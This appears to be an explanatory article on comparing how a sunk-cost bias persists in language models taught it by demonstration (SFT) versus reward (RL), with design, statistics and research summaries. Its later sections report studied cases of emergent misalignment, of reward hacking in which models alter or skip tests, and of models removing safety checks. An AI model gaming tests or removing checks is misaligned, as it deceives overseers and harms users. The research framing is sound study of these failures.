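# Teaching a language model the same bias by demonstration and by reward, and comparing how it persists

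## What does it mean to teach a model the same bias by demonstration and by reward?

The sunk-cost error is the habit of continuing a failing project because money, time or effort has already gone into it. Economists count it as an error because no decision can recover past spending, so only future costs and benefits should matter. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine that they ran an airline company and had put $10 million into a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining funds anyway. Another 60 students were told about the same rival but had not yet invested anything, and only 10 of them would have gone ahead. When Arkes and Blumer raised the price of the unstarted plane from $1 million to $10 million, 10 of 60 again said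 yes, so the low price alone does not explain why most students refused.

A language model, a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to what could come next, can acquire this error in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to reproduce example answers. To teach the error, an example could pair the question about the nearly complete plane with the answer "Yes, finish it. We have already put $9 million into this plane, and stopping now would waste it." In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several answers of its own, a grader (a fixed rule or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the model happens to answer "I would spend the last million and complete the plane", and the grader gives that 1 point and any advice to stop 0 points, the reward teaches the same error. In experiments that compare the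 two methods, the models trained on biased examples are the demonstration arm, and those trained with rewards are the reward arm.

A model that learned to approve every project would be reckless, but it would not commit the sunk-cost error, which requires past spending to affect the decision. Training by demonstration and training by reward therefore both also need a version of the question with nothing invested, where "no" is the example answer or the rewarded answer. Bias here means a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement, measured as a rate over many test items. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring such biases in language models, uses expected future value as the standard for sunk cost. The test items also have to rule out good reasons for persisting, such as private information about the project or a manager's reputation, because otherwise a "yes" is weak evidence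 of bias.

### The two objectives

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, set the two objectives side by side. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that answer, and E for an average. SFT adjusts the model so as to

minimise E[ −log π(y | x) ], where the pairs (x, y) come from the set of examples.

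The quantity in brackets falls towards zero as the model's probability for the example answer rises. It is about 3.0 at a probability of 5%, 0.7 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, SFT raises the probability of the whole text of the example, including the verdict, the stated reason and the phrasing.

RL adjusts the model so as to

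maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where the prompts x come from a training set and the answers y from the model itself.

Here r is the reward and π₀ is the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one model's distribution of answers has moved from another's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Some versions of RL leave the penalty out. Even with it, a model can still learn a bias. If we treat the plane question as a single choice, and training raises the probability of "finish it" from 10% to 90%, the KL divergence is about 1.8. At a β of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, the penalty is 0.07, while the expected reward rises by 0.8. The penalty does more to limit changes that don't raise the reward, such as a drift in writing style.

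Jiang and colleagues repeat a derivation from earlier work showing that SFT is a form of RL with an unusual reward. The reward is zero for any answer that differs from the example and, for an exact match, one divided by the model's current probability of giving that answer. SFT therefore pushes the model harder towards less likely examples. It can move a model towards an answer it would almost never have produced, whereas RL can only strengthen answers the model itself produces.

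Researchers describe this difference with the terms on-policy and off-policy ("policy" in RL means the model's way of choosing answers). On-policy data are answers from the model being trained, in its current state. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as people, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. RL on language models is mostly on-policy and SFT mostly off-policy, but neither has to be. For example, a researcher can collect a model's own biased answers and use them as SFT examples, although they become off-policy once training has changed the model.

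Training with either objective can update all of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or only a few. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that compares a model's answers with one another. GRPO works in three steps.

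1. The model answers the same prompt several times. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 answers to each question.
2. A grader scores every answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight answers to the plane question recommend finishing and score 1, and six score 0. The average is 0.25, and the adjusted scores are about +1.7 for "finish" and −0.6 for "stop".
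3. The algorithm makes the answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how much an answer can gain from a single update, and the KL penalty applies as well.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second model, but it depends on variety among the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt because an answer's score counts only relative to the others in its group.

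Reward can fail to teach a bias that the starting model rarely shows. If all eight answers recommend stopping, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that recommends finishing 1% of the time will produce at least one such answer in about 8% of groups of eight and about 47% of groups of 64. The reward arm therefore needs a starting model that already makes the error occasionally, or a preliminary step that makes the error more likely.

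The simplest kind of score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or result. Under GRPO, every word of the answer then receives the same adjusted score. An answer that says "finish, because we have spent so much" therefore gets the same score as one that says "finish, because this plane will sell well". In Arkes and Blumer's study, students with money already in the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 on average on a 100-point scale, against 34 among those without. A reward for finishing could teach a model this sort of optimism instead of any argument about waste, while an SFT example specifies both the argument and the verdict. The two arms may therefore have the same error rate but have learned different reasons for finishing.

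A reward can also favour a bias that nobody scores directly. If a simulated company pays a manager for each completed project, whatever the cost, the manager earns more by persisting with a bad project than by sensibly dropping it. Similarly, Johnson and Fowler (2009) used an evolutionary model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* to show that overconfident competitors drive out accurate ones when the prize is large enough relative to what competitors lose by fighting over it.

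### Why the origin of a bias might matter

Most biases that developers find in models are unintended. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, suggest that models may learn from human-written text to keep investing in failing projects. Alternatively, biased behaviour may have scored well at some point in training. These two origins could call for different remedies. Training on better examples is the obvious remedy to try if the model is copying biased people. But it doesn't change a scoring rule that favours the bias, so the next round of RL may bring the bias back.

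The bias remains in the model's weights after the faulty examples or the faulty grader are removed, and how it got there may or may not matter from then on. It is hard to tell from ordinary models, because developers commonly apply SFT first and RL afterwards, on top of earlier training on enormous amounts of human text. Researchers therefore use model organisms, a term from biology that here means models deliberately given a known flaw so that the flaw can be studied. In the cleanest design, they take two copies of one model, teach each the same bias by a different route until the error rates match, which is harder than it sounds, and then try to remove the bias.

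### Three tests of persistence

Distribution shift means that the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs. A model that learned the sunk-cost error from business cases might face a question about an unhappy relationship, or a task in which it has to abandon its own unproductive line of work. Counter-training is later training that opposes the bias directly, for instance with examples of people who cut their losses, or that teaches something unrelated and may erase the bias incidentally. In a prompting test, the weights stay as they are and only the instructions change. The experimenter might tell the model to disregard past spending, or might try to elicit the error from a model that seems to have lost it.

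In each case, the useful measure is the retained share, the fraction of the bias added by training that remains afterwards. If training raises the error rate from 10% to 70% and counter-training lowers it to 25%, 15 of the 60 added percentage points remain, so the retained share is one quarter.

A low rate after any of these tests may mean that the bias is absent, or only that it is hidden and would return under a different prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports an example involving conformity, the tendency to repeat a group's wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the job as a routine task, but it conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the famous psychology experiment behind the task, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the wrong one.

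As Bose points out, the name of the experiment may work as an instruction to play the part, so the result doesn't show that the model already had a conformity bias. For a trained-in bias, a fairly simple check is to give the same prompt to the starting model, before the bias was trained in. If its error rate jumps too, the prompt is producing the behaviour and the training may have little to do with it.

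Whether a model shows the sunk cost bias depends heavily on the test. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B with and without the name of the experiment, on textbook and invented scenarios, and under different personas, and found essentially no effect, whereas people show a difference of about 35 percentage points. Barkett and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini $20 million to divide between two company divisions. When the division it had backed earlier did badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the choice. People tend to give more when the earlier choice was their own. Yet when two copies of the model deliberated as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials.

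Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested for sunk-cost bias in models that search a document collection. They opened each session with a fabricated record of either ten searches down a dead end or an equal number of neutral searches. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead-end record. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. It made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the earlier work as the model's own or somebody else's. This is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation for humans, that people persist partly because they feel responsible for the original decision. The models may simply have been continuing a pattern in the text before them. A claim that a model lacks sunk-cost bias can only mean that the tests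 so far have not found it.

### Bad advice and cheating as stand-ins

Much of the evidence on demonstration and reward concerns other behaviours, since nobody has yet done the full comparison on a classic cognitive bias. One common stand-in is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to broad harmful behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When then asked for quick ways to make money, the model proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also produced emergent misalignment by RL, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, so their work is relevant to both demonstration and reward. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models by SFT with LoRA and found that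 harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question, so results from a handful of test prompts can be misleading.

The other common stand-in is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes an RL program that played a boat-racing game. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race. With language models, the typical case is code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Reward hacking arises naturally from RL, but researchers can also teach it by demonstration, by fine-tuning a model on examples of cheating.

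Both stand-ins differ from a cognitive bias in a way that could affect persistence. Developers already train most released models not to give harmful advice. Training a model organism to give such advice overrides that earlier training, and counter-training may only need to restore it. Developers are much less likely to have trained the same models to ignore sunk costs.

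## How can the two kinds of training be made comparable?

If one model learns a bias from examples and another learns it from rewards, the bias may later fade faster in one of them for reasons unrelated to the training method. The models may have trained on different prompts or for different lengths of time, or one bias may have been stronger to begin with.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models so that they mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and then trained the models further on ordinary data. On average, 31% of the edit's effect on refusals remained after SFT, and 98% remained after RL with scores from a model of human preferences. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training methods, because the runs also differed in their data and settings. About 0.1% of the SFT examples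 were written refusals, which the models learned to copy. The RL runs used only the prompts from a different dataset. They also had fewer than half as many updates, and a learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) one tenth as large. The warning also applies to comparing two ways of putting a bias in, although their experiment compared two ways of removing a change.

### The design, step by step

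1. Choose a bias with a measurable standard and write the test items. For sunk cost, an item can pair a question about a project already under way with its nothing-invested version, and the model shows the bias if it continues only the first. Keep some items out of training to decide when to stop, and keep others for the final measurement. A model chosen because it scored exactly 90% on certain items owes part of that score to luck, so its rate needs checking on fresh ones.
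2. Record the starting rate, with several answers to each question. The rate for each question matters as well as the average, for reasons given below.
3. Train both arms from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and on the same prompts. If one arm uses LoRA, the other should too.
4. Stop each arm when its bias rate on the held-out items reaches the same target, say 90%. A target near 100% would hide differences in strength. On a test of 500 items, rates of 99% and 99.99% look almost the same, although the odds of a biased answer are about 100 times higher in the second case.
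5. Apply identical tests to both arms. Counter-training should use the same data, the same number of updates and the same learning rate. Then repeat the procedure from step 3 with several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 2 and 4. The reward arm may never reach the target if its starting rate is too low, and two arms with the same bias rate will still differ in other ways.

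### Reward needs something to reinforce

With 1 point for biased answers and 0 for the rest, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both kinds, as explained earlier. If p is the model's bias rate on a prompt and G is the number of answers, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every answer is biased and the chance that none is. With eight answers per prompt, the chance of getting both kinds of answer is about 8% at a bias rate of 1%, 57% at 10% and 99% at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so the chance falls back to 57% at a bias rate of 90% and 8% at 99%, and learning slows again as the bias rate approaches 100%. If the counter-training is also RL and one arm starts it at a bias rate of 99%, most groups will contain no unbiased answer to reinforce, and the bias may survive simply for that reason.

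Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they train the model. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of the push from one prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores in its group. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer is biased and 0.50 if four are.

An average starting rate can overstate how many groups will be mixed. If the model is biased 10% of the time on every prompt, 57% of groups of eight will be mixed. If it is biased half the time on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others, the average is still 10%, but only about 20% of groups will be mixed. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, proved that uneven rates can never increase the share of mixed groups for a given average, and they measured the effect on school mathematics problems.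 Their model solved 32.5% of the problems on average. With two answers per problem, 44% of groups would be mixed if that rate applied to every problem. Only 10% were, because the model always failed on more than half of the problems and always succeeded on more than a fifth.

In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the number of answers sampled per problem, a setting unrelated to the behaviour being trained. Nie and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO for 200 updates. Average accuracy rose from 25.5% to only 28.4% with four answers per problem, but to 81.7% with eight. If a model trained by reward fails to pick up a bias, the reason may just be that it had too few answers per prompt.

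Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the starting rate directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They chose an arbitrary behaviour, producing a particular 14-word film quotation, and used SFT to make it more likely in some copies of a model and to suppress it in others. Then they applied RL with a reward for producing the quotation and no reward for near misses.

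| Model | Unmodified: before RL | Unmodified: after RL | Raised by SFT: before RL | Raised by SFT: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

For all four models, the copies in which SFT had suppressed the quotation stayed at 0%. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, made no visible progress for about 40 updates, and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. The exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to a cognitive bias, because a model can recommend finishing a doomed project in many different sentences, while the quotation is a single sequence of words.

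Partial credit can help when the starting rate is low. Clay and colleagues also trained a model on a single competition mathematics problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while also rewarding correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. For sunk cost, a grader could score how much of the remaining budget the model would spend, instead of only whether it says yes. A group of answers that all recommend stopping could then still receive different scores. However, after SFT had suppressed the correct answer to the mathematics problem, partial credit improved the intermediate steps, but the model still never solved the problem.

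Another remedy is to raise the starting rate with some SFT on biased examples. If only the reward arm gets this SFT, it learns the bias partly by demonstration, and the experiment no longer compares demonstration with reward alone. Both arms should therefore start from the checkpoint that this SFT produces, and its bias rate should count as the starting rate. A cleaner option is to choose a bias that the model already shows in 10% or 20% of its answers, though this restricts the choice of biases and may favour well-established ones.

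### Paying for the bias or for its results

A reward is direct if the grader gives a point for each biased answer. It is incidental if the grader rewards an outcome that the bias helps the model reach, as with the bonus for completed projects in the simulated company described earlier. An unintended bias is more likely to come from an incidental reward, since few developers would reward a bias on purpose.

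Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RL strengthens a behaviour that nobody set out to reward. Their subject was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not. For a small amount of optimisation,

change in bias rate ≈ s · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀).

Here s is the optimisation strength (1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty), p is the starting model's bias rate, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards of its biased and unbiased answers. The bias grows if biased answers score better on average, but it hardly changes if p is close to 0 or 1.

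As an invented example, suppose a model shows the sunk-cost error in 20% of its answers. With a direct reward, the difference between R₁ and R₀ is 1. With an incidental reward, a biased answer might earn the bonus 60% of the time and an unbiased one 45% of the time, a difference of 0.15. The initial push towards the bias is then about one seventh as strong. The model can also learn to earn the bonus in other ways, such as choosing easier projects, and may never reach a bias rate of 90%. Under stronger optimisation, the averages become a poor guide because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a few biased answers with extremely high rewards can increase the bias even if biased answers score worse on average.

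It isn't obvious what the demonstration arm should copy in the incidental case. If it copies answers selected for being biased while the reward arm learns from bonuses, the arms differ in both how they learn and what is selected. A closer counterpart would copy answers that earned the bonus. In the invented example, 25% of those answers are biased, compared with 20% of all answers. Even if the model copied them perfectly and the chances of a bonus stayed the same, it would take 13 rounds of answering, selecting and copying to bring the bias rate to 90%. With a direct reward for bias, one round is enough in principle, because every selected answer is biased. To separate the effects of learning method and selection, a study would need two groups of models that copy and two that learn from rewards, with one group in each pair trained on selection for bias and the other on selection for the outcome.

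### What the arms can have in common

Both arms can easily share a checkpoint and a set of prompts. They generally can't be matched on number of examples, amount of computation, bias rate and KL divergence from the starting model all at once, because fixing one of these usually leaves the others different.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, took care to equalise SFT and GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, such as counting the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. Both methods used the same 100 prompts and 19,200 answers sampled from the model. SFT used only the 7,961 correct answers but repeated them several times, for 1,992 updates and 15.9 million tokens (words or parts of words). GRPO used all 19,200 answers once, for 300 updates and 23.0 million tokens. On an easier set of prompts, SFT used more tokens than GRPO, at 47.2 million and 12.4 million respectively. Final accuracy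 on the main mixed set was 69.6% for SFT and 78.8% for GRPO.

This is a reasonable way to find out which method makes better use of a fixed supply of answers, but it would be a poor way to test persistence, because one arm would enter counter-training with a stronger behaviour than the other. The same objection applies to any comparison that matches the number of examples, including the sample-matched comparison of emergent misalignment by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026). It also isn't clear that an example is the same unit in both arms, since SFT trains the model on every word of an example, while GRPO gives it only one score per answer.

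Giving both arms the same amount of computation has a similar weakness. RL uses much of its computation to generate answers, so an SFT arm with the same amount would have to go through its examples many more times and might memorise their wording.

For comparing persistence, it is most useful to match the two arms on bias rate, since both then have the same amount of bias to lose. But models with equal bias rates can still differ in how far training has moved them from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and found that RL reached the same accuracy on a new task as SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Lowering the learning rate for SFT may not close this gap. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that a low learning rate made SFT less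 disruptive to the model's other abilities, but the model then fell short of the target accuracy even after five times as many passes through the data.

An experimenter could instead stop both arms at the same KL divergence, but their bias rates would then probably differ. Matching the divergence would also remove part of the effect of demonstration if demonstration makes a bias more or less persistent by moving the model further.

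For a single comparison, it is therefore sensible to match the bias rates and report the number of examples, the computation and the KL divergence. With a larger budget, researchers could measure persistence at many bias rates and KL divergences in each arm. Shenfeld and colleagues took a similar approach when they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old abilities that each method could reach. If demonstration and reward gave the same persistence whenever the KL divergence was the same, that would suggest that persistence depends on the KL divergence and not on the training method.

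Each arm also needs settings that let it learn well. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each of three sets of prompts, but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so that GRPO's lead could not be due to poorly tuned SFT. In a persistence study, the tuning should aim only at reaching the target bias rate, because also choosing the settings that make the bias last longest in one arm would partly determine the result.

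### SFT on the model's own biased answers

Even if both arms have the same bias rate, a difference between them could come from the scores or from the on-policy data that RL usually learns from. A third arm, which uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning (also called filtered SFT), helps separate these two causes. The starting model answers the training prompts, the reward arm's grader scores the answers, and SFT then trains the model on the biased ones.

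If the bias from filtered SFT lasts as long as the one from GRPO, and both outlast the bias from other people's examples, the likely explanation is that the model wrote the training text itself. If the bias from filtered SFT lasts only as long as the one from ordinary demonstration, something else about RL must matter. One candidate is that GRPO also makes answers that score below average less likely, whereas filtered SFT discards them.

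The simplest version of this arm doesn't make the two kinds of training fully comparable, because its stored answers become off-policy as the model changes, while GRPO keeps drawing new ones. Chaudhry tested the effect of this difference on a selected set of 73 prompts. SFT on answers sampled once from the starting model reached 66.9% accuracy, and GRPO reached 77.8%. Sampling new answers in three rounds raised SFT accuracy to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, comparing answers within a group, 300 refreshes instead of three, a higher learning rate or a larger supply of answers. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The 30% estimate is also uncertain because running the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

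Shenfeld and colleagues used a form of RL that draws new answers from the model at every step, gives correct ones a weight of 1 and ignores the others, which is equivalent to SFT on the model's own latest correct answers. It changed the model about as little as GRPO did and preserved other abilities similarly well. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers, but took them all from outside sources, behaved like ordinary SFT. Chen and colleagues sampled less often and got a compatible result. SFT on answers from the starting model still badly damaged other abilities, but drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data avoided most of the damage.

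These experiments suggest that using freshly sampled answers matters more than scoring them. But they measured what else a model forgets while it learns, and a method that protects old abilities may not make a new bias last. They do show that demonstration and reward are two ends of a range. An experiment that compares only the two ends can find a difference in persistence but can't show which feature of RL caused it, so the filtered-SFT arm should include a version with frequent resampling.

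Selecting only correct answers can leave hard prompts underrepresented. In Chaudhry's main mixed set, they made up a third of the prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. A filter for biased answers would likewise collect most of its examples from questions on which the model was already biased. Limiting the number of answers per question would reduce this imbalance. Studies disagree on whether it also helps to drop prompts where every answer gets the same score. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), dropping them accounts for most of GRPO's advantage over simpler methods. But Chaudhry's SFT was 2.7 points less accurate with a similar filter than without it. The disagreement may arise because the methods in the earlier paper continually sampled new answers and Chaudhry's SFT didn't.

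### Measuring what remains

The formula for the retained share is

retained share = (rate after the test − starting rate) ÷ (rate after bias training − starting rate).

In an invented experiment, the model starts with a bias rate of 20%, and training raises it to 90% in both arms, a gain of 70 percentage points. Counter-training then lowers the rate to 30% in the demonstration arm and 60% in the reward arm. The retained share is therefore 10 of the 70 points (14%) in the demonstration arm and 40 of the 70 (57%) in the reward arm. By this measure, the bias taught by reward looks four times as durable.

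The formula assumes that counter-training would have left an unbiased copy of the model at 20%. This needs checking because counter-training might also reduce the starting model's bias. Suppose it would have lowered that model from 20% to 10%. The demonstration arm would then be 20 points above that model and the reward arm 50 points above it, making the shares 29% and 71%. The reward arm's share would still be larger, but by a factor of about 2.5. Glass and colleagues ran controls of this kind. They had also edited models to give shorter answers, which averaged 59.4 tokens after RL, compared with 95.9 for unedited models given the same RL. RL alone therefore could not explain the brevity.

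The retained share becomes unstable if training added only a little bias. Glass and colleagues used a ratio of the same form and met this problem with Qwen3-14B. The edit had shortened its answers from 30.8 to 17.1 tokens, and SFT then lengthened them to 26.8, a change of about ten tokens that brought the ratio down to 29%. If one arm of a bias experiment had gained only 10 points, an error of 3 points in the final rate would shift its retained share by 30 points. The rates are therefore worth reporting alongside the shares.

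A more serious threat to the invented result is variation between seeds. Suppose that the figures of 30% and 60% are averages over three seeds per arm:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration arm, rate after counter-training | 15% | 20% | 55% | 30% |
| Reward arm, rate after counter-training | 35% | 70% | 75% | 60% |

A researcher who ran each arm only once might have got the third demonstration run and the first reward run, and concluded that the bias lasts longer when taught by demonstration. Even with all six runs, the evidence is weak. Four of the 20 ways to divide these six numbers into two labelled groups of three give a gap of at least 30 points in either direction, so a gap this large would be unremarkable if the training method had no effect.

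How much results vary between repeated training runs differs widely across experiments. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%. Nie and colleagues ran a modified form of GRPO with seven seeds and got final accuracies between 64.6% and 90.1%. According to *SD-Search* (2026), SFT generally varies less between seeds than RL, so the reward arm may need more runs than the demonstration arm. Adding test items doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating one SFT recipe with new seeds produced a spread roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted, which reflects only the sampling of test items.

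A standard statistical calculation roughly estimates the number of runs needed. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level needs about 16 seeds per arm for a gap of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The number grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap. In the invented table, the standard deviation is about 22 points and the gap is 30, so the comparison needs roughly nine seeds per arm. Most published comparisons use fewer. Chaudhry used three, but decided before training that a difference would count only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and went in the same direction on a harder set of problems.

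The repeats also have to include the bias training itself. The five runs by Glass and colleagues all started from the same edited model, so they measured only the variation from later training. Chaudhry's SFT runs all used the same set of sampled answers, which excluded the variation from sampling and probably made SFT look more consistent than it was. In a persistence study, each seed should be used to run the bias training and then the counter-training from scratch, with a new set of examples for the demonstration arm.

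## Does a rewarded behaviour spread further than a demonstrated one?

Testing the bias under distribution shift takes no further training. The experimenter asks the demonstration-trained and reward-trained models about unfamiliar subjects and compares their bias rates. The closest experiments matched the two kinds of model on something other than bias rate, or didn't match them at all.

Jørgenvåg and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards*. They studied emergent misalignment, which is itself a form of spread. They trained open-weight models by GRPO, with a language model as the grader, and by SFT on a matched number of samples. According to the summary in Puri and Prakash's *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), GRPO led to stronger misalignment than SFT after a short warm-up to get the models past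 a cold start. Rewards that looked harmless were enough to cause misalignment, so a developer can't rule it out just by checking that the grader never rewards harm.

This is the best evidence so far that reward spreads a behaviour further. But the warm-up was itself SFT, and matching the number of samples does not ensure that both arms learned the behaviour equally strongly. In an invented example, the reward arm gives bad advice on 90% of questions like those in training and 30% of unrelated ones, while the demonstration arm does so on 45% and 15%. The reward arm gives bad advice on unrelated questions twice as often, but in both arms that rate is a third of the rate on questions like those in training. Reward would then have taught the behaviour more strongly without making it spread more readily.

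### Bad advice taught by both methods

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also taught narrow bad behaviour by both methods. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code. They asked each trained model 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

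For RL, Wang and colleagues used a different model, the reasoning model o3-mini, in four of the same areas: insecure code, and advice on health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Misalignment grew with more training on the inaccurate reward, but the answers also became less coherent. They therefore measured the last checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent, with a separate limit of 15% under a looser definition of incoherence. Under this rule, an arm that loses coherence early is measured after less training.

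Wang and colleagues repeated the SFT and RL experiments on "helpful-only" versions of the models, which had not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Safety training made no meaningful difference to misalignment after SFT, but after RL the helpful-only model was substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more for on-policy training, which fits RL's dependence on the model's own answers.

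The safety-trained o3-mini still learned to give wrong answers. All the RL runs except the one on incorrect health advice eventually reached the top of their reward scale. A safety-trained model may have found milder ways of being wrong, such as honest-looking mistakes, and the grader rewarded those just as highly. If so, bad advice could spread very differently in two reward arms that produce it at the same rate, because RL reinforced whatever kind each model already tended to give.

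The training method may not have caused the difference, because GPT-4o and o3-mini are different models and only o3-mini reasons before answering. SFT on both versions of o3-mini would show whether it did. The finding about RL may not be general either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* describes experiments on 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three training environments. The effect of safety training changed direction depending on the environment's design. Larger models were safer in some environments but exploited others more harmfully.

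Wang and colleagues also find the RL result surprising, for a reason that applies to any bias. Thousands of written answers contain a lot of information, so a model trained on them could pick up a whole manner of behaving, but a reward provides only one number per answer. If that is enough to produce broad misalignment, the broad behaviour must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, suggests predicting such spread by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. This gives no clear prediction for sunk costs, because a person who always finishes doomed projects might be stubborn, wasteful or just optimistic, and each would handle an unhappy relationship differently.

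In a smaller study of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated on its tests by changing them, skipping them or hard-coding the answers. For the reward arm, they used a model from the o3-mini family that had learned during RL to cheat about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports frequent cheating without emergent misalignment. But both of Wang and colleagues' models were more likely than honest controls to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, while the o3-mini model did not. On this thin evidence, the demonstrated cheating spread at least as widely as the rewarded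 cheating.

### The same data, two measures, opposite answers

Puri and Prakash avoided comparing different models by training the same two models on the same data in two ways. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is partway between demonstration and reward, but had no RL arm. DPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like GRPO, it learns from comparisons, but its answers come from a fixed set and no grader scores new ones.

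The training data consisted of 1,000 questions on either medicine or finance, each with a harmful answer and a sound one. SFT trained the model to imitate the harmful answers, while DPO trained it to prefer them to the sound ones. The test used 799 new pairs, written by a different language model, in eight subjects, seven of which were absent from training. The score was the share of pairs in which the model gave the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token than the sound one.

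| Model | Training subject | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% |

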